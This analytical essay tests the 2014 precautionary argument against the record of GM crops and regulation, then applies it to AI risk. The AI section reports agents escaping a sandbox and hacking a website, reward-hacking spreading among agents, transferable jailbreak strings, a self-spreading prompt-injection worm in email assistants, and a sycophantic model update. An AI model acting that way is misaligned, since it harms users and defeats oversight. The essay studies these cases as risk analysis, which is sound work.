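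Genes also moved between distant species before genetic engineering. In 2015 Tina Kyndt and colleagues reported that cultivated sweet potatoes contain working *Agrobacterium* genes. They found one stretch of the bacterial DNA in all 291 cultivated samples they tested but not in the crop's close wild relatives, which suggests that early farmers selected plants that had it. People have therefore eaten a transgenic crop for thousands of years.

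Taleb and colleagues argue that natural gene transfers differ from engineered ones in having survived long selection. If that is the difference, the case against genetic engineering rests on selection and spread.

### Do engineered crops skip selection?

The critics say engineered crops face the same tests as any others. The Parrott Lab points out that breeders have to fit every variety to local temperatures, day lengths and soils, which takes far more than one or a few genes. Lusk adds that companies breed an engineered trait into many varieties, and that farmers buy only those that do well on their own land. "We do not have a seed czar", he wrote. Hayashi argued that the environment selects among all plants, whatever their origin, and that selective breeding can also change plants quickly.

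This is a good answer to anyone who thinks engineered crops face no selection at all. Taleb objects, however, that the trial is too short and covers too much land. The world area of GM crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to over 175 million in 2013, according to *International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-Biotech Applications v. Greenpeace Southeast Asia*, a 2015 ruling by the Supreme Court of the Philippines on engineered eggplants. That means the area doubled about every two and a half years. A fault that showed up within a season would have appeared while the area was small, but if it took fifteen years to show up, the crops would by then have covered well over a hundred million hectares.

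Conventional crops can spread even faster. The economist Zvi Griliches found that Iowa farmers in the 1930s took only about four years to increase hybrid corn from 10% to 90% of their corn land. Breeders had produced the hybrids by ordinary crossing. If rapid adoption makes a crop top-down, hybrid corn was more top-down than most GMOs.

Taleb et al. also object that companies do not test GM foods on people before selling them. Breeders of conventional crops do not usually test theirs on people either. Taleb et al. would say that people have learned over generations which older crops are safe to eat. But Tagliabue notes that many foods now on sale come from varieties recently created with radiation or chemicals, and nobody has generations of experience with those.

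### Escaped genes and shared traits

Charles asked for evidence that GMOs "have the propensity to spread uncontrollably". That phrase could mean that genes escape into wild plants, that companies put one trait into many varieties, or that farmers plant a single variety over a large area, and the evidence is different for each.

Taleb and his coauthors cited a 2013 atlas of escaped transgenes, and other field studies also show that engineered genes escape from cultivation. In a 2011 study, Meredith Schafer and colleagues tested 288 canola plants growing wild along roads in North Dakota and found that 231 carried an engineered gene for tolerance to a weedkiller. Two plants tolerated two different weedkillers, a combination that no company had sold.

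But an escaped gene usually needs some advantage to become common, and tolerance to a weedkiller is useless where nobody sprays it. The authors' reply cites a more worrying possibility, the "Trojan gene" described by William Muir and Richard Howard in 1999. In their model, a gene that helps male fish win mates but makes their young less likely to survive can spread through a population and drive it to extinction. The model is a counterexample to the idea that harmful genes always die out. But a natural mutation could also have the two effects that create the danger, and the model concerns one population of fish.

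Steven Novella, in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs*, considers invasive species far riskier than GMOs. He argues that even invasive species damage an ecosystem without destroying it, because a new balance eventually emerges. Some species disappear in the process, but his argument counts against expecting global ruin from an escaped crop gene.

Shared traits are a more serious danger. Lusk and Tagliabue are right that a GMO is not a single variety, and Tagliabue says breeders cross each trait into tens or hundreds of local varieties. This diversity helps if a disease attacks something that differs between those varieties, but not if the flaw is in the trait itself, which all of them share.

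Something like this happened in the United States in 1970. Seed companies had bred a form of male sterility into most of their hybrid corn so that they didn't have to remove the tassels by hand. The hybrids differed in many other ways, but about 85% of the country's corn had this trait, which made plants very vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The disease destroyed about 15% of the national crop. Companies soon returned to seed without the trait, and harvests recovered. The epidemic supports Taleb's worry about shared flaws, but it didn't involve genetic engineering.

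Weedkiller tolerance has caused a slower problem of the same kind. When farmers everywhere grow crops that tolerate the same weedkiller, they all spray it, and resistant weeds take over. Taleb and his coauthors rightly cite this as a harm. But Lusk mentions weedkiller-tolerant rice and wheat that breeders produced without genetic engineering, and relying on these crops would favour resistant weeds in the same way.

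### Monoculture and the potato famine

Growing one variety over a large area is the oldest of these dangers. "The Precautionary Principle" illustrates it with the Irish potato famine. Many of Ireland's poor lived almost entirely on one variety, the Lumper. They grew it from pieces of tuber, so the plants were genetically almost identical. A mould that arrived in 1845 repeatedly destroyed the crop, and about a million people died.

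Lusk objected that British politics was probably the main cause of the Irish famine, and he has a good case about the deaths. The same mould ruined potatoes in Belgium and the Netherlands, where far fewer people starved, and Ireland kept exporting food during the famine. Genetic uniformity helps explain why the crop failed, but much of the death toll was due to poverty and government policy.

The Irish potato famine is an awkward example for Taleb and his coauthors, who elsewhere cite the potato as a safe product of bottom-up change. Thousands of years of selection by farmers did not protect the crop from a disease that was new to Ireland.

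Charles complained that the authors had conflated genetic engineering with monoculture. They replied that they had listed the two as separate contributors to risk, and they recommended replacing monoculture with more diverse farming whether or not the crops are GMOs. They considered monoculture worse with GMOs because traditional crops have at least been proven in some ecosystem. Tagliabue responded that the two seldom occur together, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for American corn and soybeans. He is right, though, that neither requires the other, and he gives Indonesia's oil palms as an example of monoculture without engineering.

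A crop failure would have to be enormous to count as ruin. The Parrott Lab argues that no plant species grows everywhere, that most diseases need particular conditions, and that chemicals can protect a crop until breeders produce a resistant variety. A worldwide collapse would probably require several staple crops to fail on several continents, year after year. Taleb and his coauthors do not describe how this could happen, and do not think they need to.

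In *Should We Be Worried About GMOs?*, Beard and Polfer (2017) conclude, it seems rightly, that a precautionary approach to GMOs as a class goes both too far and not far enough, and that regulators should consider the role any new organism could come to play in wider systems. This rule would have covered the corn grown in 1970.

### Thirty years without a catastrophe

In 2016 the National Academies published a much larger review, *Genetically Engineered Crops*. A committee of twenty examined more than 900 publications and heard from 80 speakers. It found no substantiated evidence that the engineered foods then on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones. The committee also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with trends in western Europe, where people had eaten much less of them. It found no sign that the foods had affected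 rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease, autism or food allergies. Such a comparison would probably reveal a large effect, though it could miss a small one.

The committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, although resistant weeds and insects had become a serious problem for farmers. In a 2024 review in *Science*, Frederik Noack and colleagues reported mixed effects on biodiversity, deforestation and human health. These effects came largely from changes in pesticide use and farmland, and varied with the engineered trait.

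Farmers have grown GM crops commercially for about thirty years, which is too short a time to reveal much about the risk of very rare disasters. If each year carried the same independent risk of catastrophe, thirty safe years would show with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 9.5% a year. Mutation breeding has produced commercial crops for about ninety years, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 3.3% a year. Neither limit is low enough to be reassuring, so this uncertainty is not a reason to forbid genetic engineering while allowing mutation breeding.

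The record is more informative about smaller disasters. Suppose harms follow a power law with *α* = 1, which Taleb and his coauthors call extremely fat-tailed. For every harm above a given size, there should be about ten that are at least a tenth of that size and a hundred that are at least a hundredth of it. The absence of even moderately large disasters is therefore some evidence against this kind of fat tail. It does not rule out a single hidden flaw that causes no damage before it causes a large disaster.

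### The Philippine cases

In 2015, the Philippine Supreme Court permanently stopped field trials of Bt eggplant, which contains a bacterial gene for a protein that kills the crop's worst insect pest. AgroPages' *Supreme Court of Philippines confirms GM eggplant ban* referred readers to the 2014 paper for an explanation of the precautionary principle. The reporter added this reference, whereas the court explained the principle using the Rio declaration, the Cartagena Protocol (a treaty on trade in GMOs) and its own rules for environmental cases.

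The court drew a similar contrast, writing that combining genes from different species lacks the natural "checks and balances" of traditional breeding. Its source was an article on a general-interest website. The court's version of precaution was also far broader than the paper's, because it required only uncertainty and the possibility of serious, irreversible harm, rather than a risk of ruin. At an earlier hearing, a judge had asked a scientist whether it was absolutely certain that the trials had not violated people's right to a healthy environment, and the scientist could only answer "quite certain".

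Stopping the trials also seems inconsistent with the case for bottom-up variation. Researchers were growing the eggplants at five sites, which is close to the small local test the authors want before a crop spreads. Greenpeace, which brought the case, replied that the 200-metre pollen barriers were inadequate because honeybees can fly four kilometres. If so, a field trial of an insect-pollinated crop is not fully local, but the same is true of a trial of any new eggplant.

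Vistan (2018) pointed out that the trials had ended before the court ruled. In 2016 the court granted nine motions to reconsider and set its decision aside as moot because the permits had expired, according to *SC reverses ruling on Bt ‘talong’ tests* by PhilRice, the government's rice research institute.

The Philippine government approved commercial growing of golden rice in July 2021, but in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, PhilRice announced. The court also stopped work on Bt eggplant. It later removed one part of its order over a question of due process but, as the Inquirer reported, kept the ban on both crops for lack of "full scientific certainty". This ruling goes further than the Rio declaration because it makes uncertainty itself a reason for a ban. PhilRice appealed, and the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's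 *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

### Europe's new line

The European Union's 2001 directive on GMOs separates genetic engineering from established methods such as mutation breeding. Aerni (2019) notes in *Politicizing the Precautionary Principle* that experts widely consider mutation breeding more uncertain than genetic engineering.

In June 2026 the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). It covers targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, and cisgenesis, which adds DNA from plants that breeders could already cross with the crop. It came into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Transgenic plants remain under the old rules, on the grounds that they might carry specific risks.

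The regulation divides the plants it covers into two categories. Those in category 1 escape the GMO rules because legislators consider them equivalent to conventional plants. The main limits are:

- A plant can have at most 20 genetic changes per set of chromosomes.
- Targeted mutagenesis can insert or replace at most 20 DNA letters at a time but can delete any number.
- Each protein-coding sequence can have at most three of these targeted changes.
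- Cisgenesis can add longer stretches of DNA from the breeders' gene pool, usually only if they do not interrupt the plant's own genes.

Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* describes the rules as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetics instead of how they were made. The shift is only partial, since the limit of 20 genetic changes does not apply to conventional breeding. The rules are also quite different from what Taleb and his co-authors recommend. Developers can obtain category 1 status before any field trial, so the decision does not depend on how much selection the plant has been through or how widely farmers will grow it. Regulators consider the scale of release only for the remaining plants, which fall into category 2.

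A plant that tolerates weedkiller or produces a known insecticide automatically falls into category 2. The legislators' reason for including weedkiller tolerance is that careless use of tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet the restriction does depend on the technique, because a gene-edited maize plant with the same tolerance mutation as Clearfield maize would need authorisation as a GMO, while Clearfield itself would not.

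## Applying the argument to AI

The 2014 argument might seem to apply better to AI than to GMOs, because software can spread around the world in seconds and crops cannot. Its authors have not made that case together, and the two who have said most about AI disagree.

### What the authors think of AI

In *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, an interview from about 2024, the podcaster Joseph Walker asked Taleb whether the precautionary principle would apply to an AI that could improve itself. Taleb resisted the idea, saying that he saw no sign that AI would reproduce itself, that a robot could not climb stairs, and that people can shut down a computer. He found it strange that those who had missed the danger of GMOs were "now obsessing over AI". If AI did begin to automate AI research, he said, he would worry about it and impose constraints then.

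Much of this is consistent with the 2014 paper. The principle covers only harm that spreads, and a program confined to one machine is a local exposure. Taleb likewise opposes planting GMOs in nature but not studying them. However, Taleb and colleagues warned that with ruin "evidence may come too late", which is hard to reconcile with waiting for AI to multiply before restraining it. Taleb could reply that he is waiting for evidence that the exposure is systemic, not for evidence of harm, but with software both might appear at the same time.

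Taleb understood other people's worry to be that AI would become autonomous, and he told Walker that it had many steps to go before it did. It has come closer since then, and now does part of the research at the leading laboratories. Fortune (2026) described how OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This only partly meets Taleb's test, because escaping is not the same as multiplying.

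Taleb's 2026 remarks on AI have been about investors. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?* reports that in February he called the AI stock rally fragile because it depended on a few firms, and warned of bankruptcies among software companies. A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), says that in October he argued that the pioneers of a technology rarely make the money from it. In neither case was he warning about ruin in the 2014 sense.

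In *What is to be done?*, the abstract of a keynote talk, Read also doubts that anyone will build a real superintelligence. He writes that AI systems have less purpose of their own than an amoeba. But he thinks "Stupid AI" could "quite easily destroy or at least massively diminish humanity" by making other disasters more likely, including accidental nuclear war, financial collapse and dangerous synthetic biology. If he is right, Taleb's off switch offers little protection, because the governments and companies relying on AI would have to be willing to use it. Read doesn't estimate how much AI raises the odds of any of these disasters, so his argument gives a reason for concern but doesn't yet show a risk of ruin.

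Bar-Yam and Norman have said much less. Bar-Yam spoke during a five-day AI programme at the New England Complex Systems Institute, which he founded, but the notice in Complexity Digest (2018) does not include his views on the dangers. Norman's interview in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 9* concerns complex systems in general. He thinks people can no longer deliberately structure many systems from the top down, and gives the example of the small bones in the human ear, which were part of the jaw in our distant ancestors. An engineer who had removed those bones as useless would have deprived us of our hearing. This is a good argument against over-optimising anything, including AI, but the harm it describes is a lost opportunity.

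### Ruin without the contrast

Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) applied precaution to AI more directly in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, arguing that companies should have to show that their AI products are safe, rather than the public having to show that they are unsafe. They considered self-improving AI the most dangerous kind because it might lead to an "intelligence explosion" whose results nobody could predict. They called the demand for proof before deployment long-standing, but this demand is much closer to the 2014 version of the principle than to the Rio declaration.

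Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has since gone further. In The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast, he said that a pause would not be enough and called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. Without a ban, he argued, developers would need safety measures that never fail, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever attacks it. This is the 2014 argument about accumulating risk, with the added claim that the risk will not shrink over time because the systems keep getting harder to control. But a permanent ban must also never fail. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody evades it, the chance of evasion within a century is 63%.

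The philosopher Huw Price makes a more moderate argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of extinction from AI as fearmongering, and draws a comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management claimed to aim for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

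Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. This gives a threshold, which the 2014 paper lacks, but Price doesn't say what in AI would correspond to a flight. With one exposure to that risk a year, the chance of ruin would be about 0.1% over ten thousand years, but with 100,000 exposures a day, the number of daily flights he cites, it would be about 97% within a year.

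His conclusion is also weaker than Taleb and his co-authors' conclusion. A low bar for taking a danger seriously still allows going ahead after serious study, whereas the 2014 principle forbids going ahead without near-certainty of safety.

Legislators have so far stayed closer to Price. Ethics Unwrapped, a project at the University of Texas, describes the European Union's AI Act as an official application of the precautionary principle. The Act shares one idea with the 2014 paper, since it defines the "systemic risk" of a general-purpose model partly by the model's reach and by whether harm can propagate at scale. But it requires developers of such models to assess and reduce those risks, not to prove there are none.

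None of these arguments depends on the contrast between top-down and bottom-up change, because an AI that could cause extinction would be equally dangerous whether it was designed or evolved.

### Is AI training top-down?

Developers choose a model's structure, its training data and a loss function *L*, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. They do not write its behaviour, which depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights *θ* by a small amount:

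*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) − *η*∇*L*(*θ*(old))

Here ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 model whose settings it published, in roughly 100,000 such steps. Each step starts from the result of the last one, so training is recursive in the sense Taleb and his co-authors used when they defended selective breeding.

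AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the World Economic Forum's podcast that training an AI is more like educating a young animal than building a machine. "We don't really know what we're going to get", he said, and a playful tiger cub may or may not become a dangerous adult. AI developers cannot fully predict even the main effect of training. This is nearly the reverse of the engineering that the 2014 paper criticises, in which a designer makes a targeted change and overlooks its side effects.

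Training still lacks most of what is supposed to make bottom-up change safe. Its steps are small, but they happen in an artificial setting. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program usually ran to the right and ignored it. Thousands of rounds of selection had not revealed the fault, because running right had always earned the same reward as fetching the coin.

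The finished model also spreads far faster than any crop. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months of its release in 2022. The closest equivalent in farming would be a breeder who spends years selecting plants in one greenhouse and then grows identical cuttings on every continent. By the 2014 paper's definitions, AI is partly bottom-up in how it is made and strongly top-down in how it is released. Taleb should worry about the release, however "engineered" a neural network is.

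### Shared models and shared mistakes

Millions of people and companies rely on copies of a few models, so a hidden fault can affect all of them at once, as a shared trait did in American corn in 1970. Using models from different companies reduces this risk less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task that matched résumés to jobs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

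Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting, and people choose them too. Even so, an applicant is still harmed if every employer's software rejects them for the same bad reason. Kim and colleagues also found that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when their designs and makers differed.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The trend matters because developers increasingly use one model to check another, and a checker with the same blind spots will miss the mistakes that most need catching.

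Taleb and colleagues noted that spreading exposure over many sources of risk works best when the sources are uncorrelated, and that otherwise total exposure has to come down. Suppose a company averages the forecasts of *n* models whose errors all have variance *σ*² and pairwise correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average error is *σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.55*σ*², slightly higher than with two independent models. At that correlation, adding more models can never bring it below 0.5*σ*².

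Shared weaknesses also help attackers. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to find strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. The strings also worked on commercial models whose internal workings the researchers could not see. They succeeded on about two-thirds of the requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are obsolete, but the result suggests that diversity can protect against such attacks if the models differ in the right way.

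### When errors spread between agents

A fault in an AI model is present in every copy, so it does not have to spread from one copy to another. But AI agents that work together can also pass faults to each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reported 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

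Contagion explains the network figures better than the idea that agents in similar situations cheat for similar reasons. The figures fit both explanations, but agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection. This weakens the argument that bottom-up variation is safe, because an agent can copy a trick even after seeing it rejected, whereas a plant variety that fails leaves few offspring.

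This is still far from ruin. The agents were cheating in experiments, and more than half of those with a cheating neighbour did not cheat. Rates of cheating measure how readily a fault can spread, but not how much damage it could do. In the 2014 paper's terms, they are evidence that this kind of exposure can be systemic, but they don't show whether it has fat tails.

The larger difficulty for Taleb and his co-authors is that contagion doesn't require top-down design. They cite the internet as a model of safe, incremental innovation. But in 1988 one graduate student, Robert Morris, made a small, local change on that open platform when he released a self-copying program, apparently as an experiment. A mistake made the program copy itself far too often, and it disabled an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then connected.

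AI agents can carry the same kind of infection. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built test email assistants and sent them a message with instructions to copy those same instructions into other emails. The assistants copied the instructions and passed them on.

Epidemiologists describe such spread by the reproduction number *R*, the average number of new cases each case causes. If *R* stays below 1, an outbreak that begins with one case reaches 1/(1 − *R*) cases on average, which is 2 when *R* = 0.5 and 100 when *R* = 0.99. If *R* stays above 1, the outbreak can grow until it runs out of hosts. *R* depends on how many others each agent contacts, how easily the fault passes between them and how quickly somebody removes it. Whether the fault came from a large laboratory or a hobbyist matters only if it changes one of these factors.

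If AI agents could copy themselves, selection would favour those that copied themselves best, whether or not they were useful to anyone. This would be true even if many small developers produced many slightly different agents, which would look like bottom-up variation. Pathogens evolve through the same kind of selection, and in a well-connected population gradual evolution has not made them safe.

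### Gradual release as the bottom-up path

A bottom-up argument also supports the opposite conclusion. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that releasing less powerful systems first would let society adapt and help developers avoid having only one chance to get things right. OpenAI had tried something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months while researchers looked for misuse.

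Taleb and his co-authors would probably agree with much of this, since they wrote that "local failure serves as information for improvement". But a release to hundreds of millions of people is hardly local. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the update, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

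The quick withdrawal is an advantage over crops, because nobody can recall a gene from wild plants in three days. The trial was less reassuring, because it selected for what users liked and they liked the fault. Gradual release works when failures are visible, people dislike them and developers can reverse them. It would work much less well against an AI that behaved well until it had spread widely, or against a model whose weights anyone could download and keep.

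A demand for proof before release has the opposite weakness. Bronwyn Howell, an economist interviewed by the AEI, a Washington think tank, contrasted AI with medicines, for which earlier testing gives some idea of which doses are safe. She argued that nobody knows in advance everything some AI systems can do, so regulators do not know which harms to guard against and may block useful applications. But if nobody knows what to test for, developers also cannot meet the 2014 burden of proof, and passing the existing tests is only weak evidence of safety.

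### More models or fewer?

Taleb and colleagues advise both barriers and diversity, which go together for crops but can conflict for AI. If ten independently built models each have a 1% chance of a disastrous fault, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10²⁰, but the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%. Ten models are therefore vastly safer than one if disaster requires everything to fail together, as in a food shortage, but almost ten times as dangerous if a single escaped system is enough.

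Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, are mainly concerned with the first kind of failure. They reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence and expect AI to spread through society gradually. They argue that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would leave many applications dependent on the same model, a vulnerability like the world's reliance on Microsoft Windows, which worms exploited in the 2000s. They prefer to make society resilient, so that it can absorb failures and recover.

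Yampolskiy is worried about the second kind, in which resilience comes too late and every additional developer adds another chance of disaster. On that view, a halt makes sense if somebody can enforce it. Barriers are useful on either view because they limit how far a shared or contagious fault can spread. Testing a system behind a working barrier is also one of the few ways to learn from failure without risking everything. But the barrier has to contain the system being tested, which the sandbox around OpenAI's agents failed to do.
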